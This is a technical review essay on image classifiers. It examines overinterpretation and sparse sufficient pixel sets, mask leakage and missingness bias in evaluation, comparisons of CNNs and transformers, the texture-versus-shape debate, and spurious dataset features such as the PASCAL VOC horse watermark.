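Carter and colleagues claim that image networks make confident decisions based on pixels that mean nothing to people. They also claim that these pixels are "valid statistical patterns of the benchmark", meaning that they correlate with the correct label in the test set as well as in the training set. If both claims are true, an ordinary accuracy test cannot reveal overinterpretation, just as it cannot reveal a shortcut.

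The second claim also means that much of the problem lies in the data rather than the networks. Carter told MIT EECS that overinterpretation is "a dataset problem". The article suggests that training may require pictures of objects against uninformative backgrounds rather than photographs collected from public sources. It also proposes using sufficient sets to check a system before it is deployed. For example, if the smallest set that makes a self-driving car's network classify an image as "stop sign" is a tree branch, the car might stop where it shouldn't.

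The researchers expect networks that depend on these patterns to be fragile outside the benchmark, but their results on CIFAR-10.1 do not show this. That test set has 2,000 newer pictures, drawn from the same image collection as CIFAR-10 and in a similar way. ResNet18 classified 88.9% of the full pictures correctly and 89.4% of its own 5% pixel subsets. New networks trained on CIFAR-10 subsets classified 89.5% of the CIFAR-10.1 subsets correctly. All three scores are about 5 or 6 points lower than on CIFAR-10, so accuracy fell about as much on the subsets as on the full pictures. Results might differ for pictures from a very different source.

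The claim that the pixels are valid signals depends mainly on the retraining experiment, which has a possible flaw. The original network processed each whole test picture, and the search kept the pixels that best supported its answer. Only then did a new network receive the subset, so the positions of the pixels could reveal that answer, whatever their colours. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) analyses this problem, mask leakage, under the name "class information leakage". Mask leakage would also fit the finding that accuracy depended mostly on which network had chosen the pixels.

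## Are the sparse pixels real evidence or an effect of masking?

Carter and colleagues' main evidence that the sparse pixels carry a real class signal is their retraining experiment, in which new networks reached 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Mask leakage could undermine this evidence. If the new networks learned to predict the first network's answer from the positions of the pixels, their accuracy mostly reflects how well the first network classified the full images.

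### How positions can give away the class

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues illustrate mask leakage with a dataset of two classes, pictures with an object on the left and pictures with one on the right. A sensible ranking method puts the object's pixels at the top. Suppose researchers blank out those pixels and train a new network on the rest. Each picture now has a hole where the object was, so the network can classify every picture correctly from the position of the hole alone.

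Carter and colleagues kept the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, but the positions of the kept pixels can also reveal the class. If a ranking keeps only pixels at the bottom of the image for one class and only pixels at the top for the other, a network can get a perfect score whatever the colours are.

Rong and colleagues measure the leak with mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two equally common classes, the uncertainty about the class C is 1 bit, so an image that settles the class supplies 1 bit. More mutual information almost always allows higher accuracy. Let x′ be the masked image and M the mask, meaning the pattern of kept and blanked positions. One can add up what x′ and M together reveal about C by starting with either of them:

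I(C;M) + I(C;x′|M) = I(x′;C) + I(C;M|x′)

The vertical bar means "given". Rearranging this gives the amount of class information available to the new network:

I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

- I(C;x′|M) is the feature information, or what the visible colours add for someone who already has the mask.
- I(C;M) is the mask information, or what the positions reveal by themselves.
- I(C;M|x′) is the mitigating term, or what the mask would still add for someone who already has the masked image.

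A retraining test is supposed to measure the feature information. But if the blanked pixels are easy to spot, anyone with x′ can work out M, so the mitigating term is zero and the mask information counts in full towards the score. In the left-and-right example, the mask alone determines the class. The feature information is then 0, the mask information is 1 bit and the mitigating term is 0, which still gives a perfect score.

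Blanked pixels are easy to detect when they all have the same colour. Rong and colleagues filled the gaps in CIFAR-10 images with the dataset's average colour, as Carter and colleagues did, and trained a small network that distinguished filled pixels from original ones with almost no mistakes. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, with no image colours, using masks from eight ranking methods. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the most informative masks, compared with about 85% for their network on full images. None of the eight methods was backward selection, so the 80% figure may not apply to Carter and colleagues' subsets. But the result shows that a mask alone can contain most of the information a network needs to classify CIFAR-10 images.

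One remedy is to make the gaps harder to see. Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, while *Hide&Seek* (2026) fills the gaps with random draws from the data. The choice of filling can change a study's conclusions. Rong and colleagues ranked the eight methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.61 with the noisy averages.

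### Accuracy followed the network that chose the pixels

Carter and colleagues did not train a network on their masks alone, so any leakage in their study must be inferred from their tables. The most telling figures come from networks trained on pixels selected using a different kind of network. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, and its last row gives the original network's accuracy on the pixels selected for it.

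| Network | Full images | 5% chosen by ResNet20 | 5% chosen by ResNet18 | 5% chosen by VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.1% |
| New ResNet18 | 95.2% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| New VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| The network that chose the pixels | – | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |

ResNet20, the smallest of the three, makes about a third fewer errors with the 5% of pixels chosen by a ResNet18 than with the whole picture. Blanking out 95% of a picture can't add information about the object, but the choice of what to blank can pass on a better network's conclusion. The scores in each subset column are also nearly identical. With pixels chosen by a ResNet, every new network finished within about 0.2 percentage points of the network that chose them. This is what one would expect if the new networks had learned to recover the first network's answer.

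Carter and colleagues instead conclude from the same figures that the subsets contain a valid signal that any network can use and no model-specific features, because the kind of network made so little difference. But leakage would produce the same result, since any reasonably good network can learn to recognise a pattern of dots.

The label may also leak through colour. Suppose the search tends to keep blue pixels whenever the first network predicts "airplane". Those pixels are really in the image, but many pictures of ships and birds also contain a few blue pixels, and the search would have kept other pixels from those pictures. The new network then learns the class from the search's tendency to keep blue. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) covers this case by defining a selection method as leaking the label if knowing which method selected the values changes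 the probability of a label given those values. A network trained on masks alone would not detect this kind of leak.

As a precaution, the researchers made their search support the class that the first network predicted, not the true label, so it adds no information about the true class when the prediction is wrong. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that a ranking method with access to the true labels can pick features that predict the label better than the complete input does, while a method with only the prediction cannot do so on average. The masks therefore encode the first network's prediction, which is right about 95% of the time, but not the true label itself. The paper also proves that choosing features to suit a predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is, which is consistent with the networks' higher confidence on the subsets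 than on full images.

Tests on full images support the same conclusion. Networks trained on random 5% subsets of pixels often scored higher on these images than networks trained on selected pixels. Carter and colleagues said the latter scored poorly (about 21% for ResNet18) because full images were unfamiliar to them, but full images were just as unfamiliar to the networks trained on random pixels. When the researchers randomly cropped and mirrored the training images, networks trained on selected pixels scored between 10.9% and 14.3% on full images, barely above guessing, while those trained on random pixels scored between 21.0% and 37.1%. Without the cropping and mirroring, the two kinds of ResNet showed the same pattern, but VGG16 did better after training on selected pixels (41.6%, compared with 25.7% for random pixels).

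Cropping and mirroring lowered accuracy on the selected subsets by less than 1.5 points for all three kinds of network. Both move the pixels, which should hurt a network that has memorised exact positions, so the small drop is evidence against this simplest form of leakage. If the new networks do use the mask, they probably use the pixels' relative positions or the colours that the search tends to keep.

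### What random pixels can do

A random mask can't reveal an image's label, because chance decides which pixels stay. Carter and colleagues trained new networks on random subsets of pixels as a baseline, and these results are better evidence about the data than the results they emphasise. On CIFAR-10, about 51 random pixels per image were enough for 50% to 54% accuracy, five times what guessing would achieve. On ImageNet, random pixels did much better than that.

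| New networks trained and tested on 10% of pixels | Right label first | Right label in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, selected pixels | 71.4% | 83.7% |
| Inception v3, random pixels | 64.5% | 85.4% |
| ResNet50, selected pixels | 65.7% | 80.5% |
| ResNet50, random pixels | 55.7% | 79.1% |

Inception v3 classifies 77.2% of full images correctly, so a random tenth of the pixels preserves more than four-fifths of its accuracy. Selecting the pixels instead of taking them at random adds only 7 points and lowers the top-five score. Leakage could explain why the two scores move in opposite directions. A mask that reveals the first network's top choice helps a new network match that choice, but when the choice is wrong, the mask does little to help the new network find the right label among the runners-up.

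Random pixels work so well because photographs are highly redundant. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between pixels that share a side and 0.82 between diagonal neighbours, so one pixel reveals a good deal about those around it. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2026) removed 90% of each picture in CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and trained new networks on the rest. Accuracy was 62.0% when they removed random single pixels and 5.3% when they removed one random rectangle of the same total area. Scattered pixels preserve a rough view of the whole scene, whereas removing such a large rectangle usually removes the bird.

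This makes the ImageNet result less strange. A tenth of an Inception v3 image is about 8,900 pixels, roughly as many as in a full 95 by 95 image. People recognise most CIFAR-10 images at 32 by 32, so they might well recognise many objects from a random tenth of an ImageNet image's pixels, perhaps after some practice. Carter and colleagues did not test this. On CIFAR-10, 5% of the pixels is only about as many as in a 7 by 7 image, so it is much more plausible there that the networks used information that people could not.

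Random masks could also provide a cleaner test of the selected pixels. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proposed an evaluation called EVAL-X that trains a network to classify from any subset of the input. According to Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, each pixel is masked with a probability of 50% during training. Because the masks are random, the network cannot learn to link particular masks to particular classes, so it has to classify the selected pixels by their values. For Carter and colleagues' subsets, the training masks would need to be much sparser, with about 5% of pixels visible. Carter and colleagues had already trained networks on random 5% subsets, but they report no test of those networks on the selected subsets. A score near 95% would have strongly supported their interpretation, while a score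 near 50% would have suggested leakage. The test would not remove the bias towards colours that favour the predicted class, so even a high score would need some care in interpretation.

### Networks that never trained on masked images

Besides the retraining experiment, Carter and colleagues ran sparse images through the original networks, which had trained only on complete pictures. Mask leakage doesn't apply to these networks because they had no chance to learn to infer the class from the positions of the kept pixels. But an image with 95% of its pixels blanked out is very different from the pictures they trained on, so their predictions may partly reflect the blanks.

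Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied that reaction in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They took 10,000 ImageNet validation images and removed 16-by-16-pixel squares, either in random order or by how much each one stood out in a saliency map. For ResNet-50, they painted the squares black. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, they left the squares out of the input, which is possible because a transformer processes an image as a set of separate patches.

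When half of each picture was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". In one example, it labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were missing. The researchers used WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, to measure how closely the new labels were related to the old ones. Once a quarter of the picture was missing, the changed predictions were largely unrelated to the image. ViT-S usually kept its original prediction or changed to a related class.

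The bias also occurs with fillings other than black and in models other than ResNet-50. Jain and colleagues got very similar results when they filled the squares with the dataset's average colour, the filling that Carter and colleagues use. They also found the bias in Inception v3, VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. On enlarged CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-50 again changed its predictions much sooner than ViT-S.

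Carter and colleagues' own baselines show signs of the same problem. The original Inception v3 classified only 0.75% of ImageNet pictures correctly from a random tenth of the pixels, but new networks of the same design reached 64.5% after training on such pictures. The remaining pixels therefore contained class information that the original network could not use. On CIFAR-10.1, which has equal numbers of pictures in each class, five ResNet20 networks trained on full images all scored exactly 10.00% when given a random 5% of the pixels, the same score a network would get by giving every picture the same label.

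Missingness bias can't fully explain the sparse sufficient sets. By itself it pushes a network towards unrelated labels, while Carter and colleagues' search finds masks that keep the original label at high confidence, so something about the chosen pixels must lead the network to that label. But there are more than 10^80 ways to keep 51 pixels out of 1,024, and the search keeps whichever pixels hold the confidence up. Some of that confidence may come from the mask. A bright pixel surrounded by flat grey keeps its original colour but forms a sharp contrast that did not exist in the photograph. That weakens Carter and colleagues' distinction between overinterpretation and adversarial examples, which rests on the pixels being unmodified.

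The response to the selected pixels is mostly specific to one network. Other networks trained on full images correctly classified 26% to 29% of one ResNet18's pixel subsets, compared with about 10% of random subsets, so the selected pixels contain something that several networks respond to.

Jain and colleagues found that ResNet-50 largely lost the bias when they removed half the squares from its training images. Retraining therefore fixes the problem of unfamiliar inputs, so Carter and colleagues had good reason to do it. But they retrained on selected masks, which makes leakage possible.

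Their second defence is the calibration check, in which ResNet18's sufficient sets grew only slightly after recalibration. This doesn't rule out missingness bias. The average sizes before and after recalibration cover different pictures, because the number that reached a confidence of 0.99 fell from 8,596 to 5,934. More importantly, the researchers chose the adjustment using complete test pictures, so it corrects overconfidence on those but may not do so on images that are 95% blank.

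### Where the chosen pixels lie

The positions of the selected pixels depend heavily on details of the search. On CIFAR-10, the pixels selected for ResNet20 clustered at the bottom edge. Carter and colleagues moved the cluster away from that edge by adding random noise with a variance of one trillionth to the network's outputs, which was enough to break ties. The cluster therefore came from the order in which the program considered pixels, not from anything in the photographs.

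The remaining explanation for why the gradient-based search favours the edges on CIFAR-10 is that it estimates a pixel's effect from a slope, whereas the exact search measures the effect by masking the pixel. Ties don't explain the preference. Neither does masking pixels in blocks, because in this comparison the researchers had the gradient-based search mask one pixel at a time, like the exact search.

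Slopes can be a poor guide to which pixels matter. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset in which each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains the same fixed pattern for every class. In standard networks, the pixels with the steepest slopes lay in both blocks, including the uninformative one. The researchers attribute this to other images in which the digit is in the opposite position. They rank pixels by the size of each slope on the complete image, while Carter and colleagues also use the slope's sign and recalculate it after every step, so the problem may not fully apply to Carter and colleagues' method. The result is still a reason to distrust pixel maps based on slopes alone.

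Carter and colleagues answer that the choice of algorithm doesn't affect overinterpretation. Both searches find pixel sets that look meaningless to people, and the network's confidence confirms that every set is sufficient. This is a good answer to the objection that the sets are search errors, but it doesn't support their claim about ImageNet backgrounds, which depends on where the pixels lie.

### Which half of the claim stands

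The evidence supports a weaker claim about the data than the one Carter and colleagues made. Choosing pixels at random can't leak the class, so the 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is firm evidence that a few dozen scattered pixels carry information that generalizes to new images from the same source. It is much less certain that 5% of the pixels carry enough information for 95% accuracy. Leakage fits the cross-network figures better than the researchers' explanation does, but only a direct test could show how much of the 95% accuracy it accounts for.

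The claim about networks is well supported for masked images. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 assign confidences of 0.99 to sparse images that people can hardly classify, which is reason enough not to treat high confidence as proof that a recognisable object is present. The experiments give much weaker support to the idea that the same networks classify ordinary, complete photographs using those pixels. Testing that idea requires pictures that still look like photographs after the researcher has changed them.

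## Do newer networks rely on more of the image?

Carter and colleagues ran almost all their experiments on convolutional networks designed around 2015. Some newer networks can give the same answer from an even smaller part of the image. But most of them also lose less accuracy when parts of an image are missing or scrambled, so a small sufficient set doesn't prove that a network relies on little of the image.

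Carter and colleagues tried one newer network, a vision transformer that classified 83.9% of ImageNet validation images correctly. They ran their gradient-based search on it with a confidence threshold of 0.9 and concluded from the resulting pictures that it overinterprets too. They didn't report its average set size, its accuracy on pixel subsets or any results from people, so we can't tell from these examples whether transformers overinterpret more or less than older networks.

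### Sufficient sets in 15 networks

Kelly and colleagues compared 15 networks, three from each of five families. Inception and ResNet are older convolutional designs. ConvNeXt is a convolutional design updated with ideas from transformers, ViT is the standard vision transformer, and EVA is a ViT enlarged to up to a billion parameters. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, the researchers looked for a minimal set of pixels that left the network's top prediction unchanged.

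The search tool, ReX, works with regions instead of single pixels. It divides the image into four parts, covers them in every combination and records which combinations keep the label. It then scores each part by how much it influences the label, splits the parts in successful combinations into smaller ones and tests those the same way. ReX repeats this procedure 20 times, starting from a different random division each time, and combines the scores into a map. Finally, it restores pixels to a blank image, highest score first, until the original label returns.

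| Network | Average set, as a share of the image | Accuracy on 500 validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 23.9% | 80.0% |
| ResNet152-D | 13.4% | 82.8% |
| ViT Huge V1 | 15.6% | 88.2% |
| ViT Large | 9.9% | 90.0% |
| EVA Giant | 5.4% | 89.4% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Huge v1 | 5.0% | 89.0% |

The newest designs have the smallest sets, but the trend is weak. ViT Huge V1 needed more of the image than any of the three ResNets, and ViT Large was the most accurate network although its sets were almost twice the size of EVA Giant's. The networks also differ in input size and in the data their developers used before fine-tuning them on ImageNet, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of design.

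Different networks' sets shared few pixels. The researchers measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets. It is 0 for sets that share nothing and 1 for identical sets. Average overlap between the most accurate networks of each family ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Differences in set size partly explain these low scores. Sets of average size for EVA Giant and Inception v4 would score only about 0.38 even if EVA Giant's lay entirely inside Inception v4's. But EVA Giant's and ConvNeXt's sets are similar in size, and their overlap was only 0.29.

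Networks whose sets overlap little may still respond to the same things, because an image can have several sufficient sets and this study used only the one that ReX ranked highest. Networks can also treat similar sets of pixels differently. In a photograph of a home theatre, EVA and one of the ConvNeXt networks had very similar sets, but EVA labelled the picture "home theater" and ConvNeXt labelled it "television".

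### Why two searches disagree

Both studies tested an Inception v3 on ImageNet. Carter and colleagues needed 9.1% of the image on average to keep the network's confidence at 0.9, whereas Kelly and colleagues needed 23.9% to keep the same class in first place. Kelly and colleagues used the weaker condition, so one would expect them to need less of the image.

Part of the gap may come from the choice of images, since Carter and colleagues searched only images that the network classified with a confidence of at least 0.9. The searches also build different kinds of sets, because a gradient-based search can collect isolated pixels from anywhere in the image, while ReX scores a pixel by the regions that contain it. Isolated pixels can be combined in far more ways than connected regions, so the gradient-based search has more chances to find a small set that happens to work. Set size therefore depends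 partly on the search method, and sizes from the two studies are not comparable.

The sets also lie in different places. Carter and colleagues found that Inception v3's pixels clustered near the borders of the photographs. According to Kelly and colleagues, ReX sets almost always lie inside or overlap the area a person marked as the object. They base this on earlier evaluations of ReX and did not measure it for their 15 networks. They also count a set as overlapping if it only touches the object. Still, the difference is another reason to doubt that the clustering at the borders reveals a reliance on backgrounds.

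The results for errors also conflict. Misclassified images had smaller sets than correctly classified ones in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but larger sets under ReX. After adjusting for differences between networks, Kelly and colleagues estimate that misclassification adds about 2.6 percentage points of image area to the set, an effect they call small and possibly of little practical use.

The two rules for including images could produce this conflict. Carter and colleagues studied only mistakes made with at least 0.99 confidence. Kelly and colleagues included every mistake, and in many the winning class was probably only just ahead. Suppose a network's confidence is 0.35 for "hyena" and 0.30 for "grey fox". Masking a small area could put "grey fox" ahead, so the search must keep much of the picture to preserve "hyena". If the confidence in "hyena" is 0.99, much more of the picture can be masked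 before another class overtakes it. The datasets may also matter, because ImageNet has many closely related classes and CIFAR-10 has only ten broad ones. Running both searches on the same images and networks would separate these explanations.

### Narrow evidence or tolerance of masking

A network might keep its label with 5% of the image because it never uses much more than that, or because it is good at recognising objects when most of the picture is blank, as a person can recognise a zebra from a patch of stripes. Kelly and colleagues consider both possibilities, suggesting that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting and that networks with large sets, such as Inception, cope poorly with masked images.

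Removing parts of the image at random helps distinguish these explanations, because nobody has chosen the remaining parts to suit the network. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) cites an experiment in which Naseer and colleagues randomly removed half of the regions in ImageNet pictures. DeiT-S, a small transformer, still reached 70% accuracy, while ResNet50 fell to 0.1%. A network that relied on one small part of each picture would often lose that part and fail. Tolerance of masking therefore probably explains much of why some newer networks have small sets. Missingness bias probably explains much of ResNet50's drop in accuracy.

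Jiang, Khorram and Li also studied how the parts of an image combine. They divided each of 5,000 ImageNet images into a 7-by-7 grid, which is coarse enough to make it harder for a search to exploit odd arrangements of pixels. They then searched for minimal combinations of squares that, with the other squares blurred, gave at least 90% of the network's confidence in the full image. From these combinations, they removed squares one at a time and counted the smaller combinations that still gave at least half of the full confidence.

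The counts separate two kinds of behaviour. A *disjunctive* network can use any one of several small sets of squares, but its confidence drops quickly when a square is missing from the set in use. A *compositional* network bases its confidence on several parts together, and removing one lowers it only slightly.

| Network | Sufficient sets found per image | Squares per set (of 49) | Smaller combinations with at least half the confidence |
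|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, older training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2, modern training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S trained to imitate a convolutional network | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Here the sets cover 12% to 16% of the image, a much narrower range than in Kelly and colleagues' study. The two studies used different networks, which could explain the difference, but a blurred copy is also much closer to a photograph than blank pixels are. We would expect the narrower range if some older networks had needed larger sets because they handled blank areas poorly.

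ConvNeXt-T and the ordinary transformers are far more compositional than the ResNets. Larger sets have more subsets, which could inflate the counts for Swin-T and DeiT-S, but ConvNeXt-T's sets are smaller than those of the older ResNet50 and its count is 18 times as high. Some caution about the averages is still warranted, because ten sets of six squares have only 620 smaller subsets in total. A minority of images with much larger sets must therefore account for most of ConvNeXt-T's average of 5,360, unless the count includes some subsets more than once.

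To find the cause, the researchers changed one design element at a time. Normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a network to keep training stable, mattered most. Older convolutional networks usually use batch normalisation, which rescales each channel (one grid of these numbers) separately. Transformers usually use layer normalisation, which rescales across channels. Switching from layer to batch normalisation cut the number of smaller combinations by about 80%, from 3,090 to 673 in a version of ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in a version of Swin. Jiang, Khorram and Li suggest that batch normalisation allows a few very large values to dominate the prediction. The difference between older and newer networks is therefore not explained only by whether they use convolution or attention, the transformer's mechanism for combining information from different patches.

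Kelly and colleagues object that this method's threshold is a fraction of the network's own confidence, so a combination can count as sufficient even when another class comes first. If the confidence in the full image is 0.30, a combination needs only 0.27, and the network's confidence in some other class could be 0.60. The objection is sound for uncertain images, but it cannot apply when the full-image confidence is above about 0.56, because 90% of that is more than half. It affects the counts of smaller combinations more, because they need only half of the original confidence. Their own rule has the opposite weakness, as they acknowledge that their sets sometimes give very low confidence in the top class.

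A further experiment suggests that newer networks can use a wider range of features. Jiang, Khorram and Li ranked the parts of each image by their importance to one network, then revealed them in that order to another. Parts chosen for older convolutional networks worked well for every family of networks, but parts chosen for ConvNeXt worked much less well for the older networks. The researchers infer that the older networks use fewer features, and that newer networks probably use most of those features too. But the older networks may also have done badly because they are worse at handling partly hidden images.

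### The claim of a texture bias

If networks recognise objects by their surfaces, a small part of an image could be enough to classify it, because a patch of fur has much the same texture as the whole animal. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) rely on texture, using images whose texture and shape come from different classes. They made 1,280 such images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with a confidence of 0.64.

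People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose from 16 categories. They followed shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. ResNet-50 did so in 22.1%, VGG-16 in 17.2%, and AlexNet, an older network, in 42.9%.

To test whether this preference was built into the networks, Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet training pictures in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. When a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures gave an answer that matched either the shape or the texture, it followed shape 81% of the time. The same design can therefore learn to favour shape when shape is the more useful cue in its training data.

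Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed that a network can do well on ImageNet using only local detail. They altered ResNet-50 to compute the evidence for each class separately from each small patch, then average it over all patches. The resulting network, BagNet, ignores how the patches fit together, so in principle five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle would. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct label was among BagNet's top five for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's.

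Each patch's contribution is easy to trace in a BagNet. For "tench", a fish that anglers hold up in many ImageNet pictures, the patches that contributed most often showed fingers against a greenish background. A BagNet can therefore use a known spurious feature from small patches alone.

A BagNet's high accuracy shows that ImageNet's labels are largely predictable from local patches, but not that ordinary networks ignore how the patches are arranged. To test that, Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures into textures that preserved local patterns. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognize. They also masked separate parts of an image, first one at a time and then together. In a BagNet, the effect of masking well-separated parts together equals the sum of their individual effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16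 for parts more than 30 pixels apart, but less so for deeper and more accurate networks, which combine information over longer distances.

### Removing one cue at a time

A conflict test measures which of two conflicting cues a network follows, not how much it needs each cue to classify an ordinary photograph. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also find faults in the test. Its textures still contain colours and bits of outline, and they cover the background as well as the object, which gives the texture class more area. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline, which may have biased them towards shape.

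Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 categories. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, and each saw only one version of any picture. The table shows accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

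| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, older training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

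The older ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy when fine texture was removed from the images, but only 28% when local shapes were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in texture bias. With modern training, which lasts longer and alters the images in more varied ways, the same ResNet50 design kept 62% of its accuracy when local shapes were broken up, about as much as ViT. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people. EfficientNet did worse than the older ResNet50 on local shape, so a more recent design does not guarantee robustness.

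Shuffling tiles disrupts shape, but it also creates hard seams across the picture, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may affect the results. VGG-16 lost fairly little accuracy on Brendel and Bethge's scrambled textures, which have no such grid of seams, and this is a reason to take the concern seriously. Modern training may also have prepared networks for the test, since it sometimes alters pictures in ways that resemble shuffling, such as cutting out a part. The comparison with people is firmer than the comparison between cues, because people and networks classified the same shuffled pictures. The older ResNet50 lost far more of its accuracy than people did.

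Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, challenge the comparison between cues directly. If shuffling destroys more information about the class than smoothing does, a network will lose more accuracy under shuffling whichever cue it relies on. They therefore measure the damage separately from any of the tested networks. Using simple hand-designed image features, they calculate J, the spread between the classes divided by the spread within them. The loss of class information is then

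SDI = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. An SDI of 0 means that the classes are as easy to separate as before. The researchers blurred pictures to weaken texture and warped them smoothly to weaken shape, which avoids the seams. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested, including ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, kept less accuracy under blurring than under warping. On this measure, their reliance on texture is the stronger one.

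This only partly restores the original claim, because blurring also weakens the edges that define local shape. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, blurred pictures scored 0.66 for preserved shape, compared with 0.80 for the edge-preserving filter. Also, two kinds of damage that are equal for hand-designed features may not be equal for a neural network. In both studies, most of the transformers tested were more robust than older convolutional networks. In the 2026 study, five transformers kept 84% of their accuracy on average under a typical blur, and the five convolutional networks kept 68%.

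The original preference scores are also less reliable than they once seemed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that when convolutional networks could choose from all of ImageNet's labels, they named the shape class for only 4% of the conflict images and the texture class for 21%. The usual score ignores the other answers, about three-quarters of the total, which matched neither class. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures also gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

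Kim and colleagues built a new test with clearer pictures from ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape and ten that they recognise mainly by texture. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference. The new figure depends on which classes the researchers chose, so it isn't a final measurement either. But because the preference disappeared when the pictures changed, the old result is weak evidence that texture preference is a fixed property of convolutional networks.

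Training data also affect which cues a network relies on. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50s with the same basic routine on everyday photographs, medical images, and aerial or satellite images. The networks trained on everyday photographs lost the most performance when local shape was disrupted. Networks trained on most of the medical datasets depended heavily on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than the other two groups did.

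## Which spurious features have been found in ImageNet?

Several groups of researchers have searched image datasets for spurious features that a person can name, and in ImageNet they have found hundreds, including bird feeders, graffiti and ice-hockey players. These searches identify the particular object or mark that a class depends on, whereas tests of shape, texture and colour measure only what kind of cue a network uses. The most direct evidence is that networks still assign ordinary photographs to an object's class when the photographs show the spurious feature but not the object.

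### The source tag on the horses

The best-known case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, an older benchmark with 9,963 photographs and 20 classes. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that collects statistics about small edge patterns and computes a weighted score from them. The comparison used average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures of a class above all others. The network scored far higher on cats (81% to 60%) and dogs (76% to 42%), but the two models almost tied on horses (81.6% to 80.5%).

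The researchers examined what each model relied on by dividing its score among the pixels and drawing the shares as a heatmap. The network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider. The older classifier's was brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures have a line of text naming their source. Nobody noticed this text for almost a decade. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the dataset's images came from an automatic crawl of Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark.

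Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures, which gives stronger evidence than a heatmap. After they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer classified it as a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the same classifier predicted "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network's prediction.

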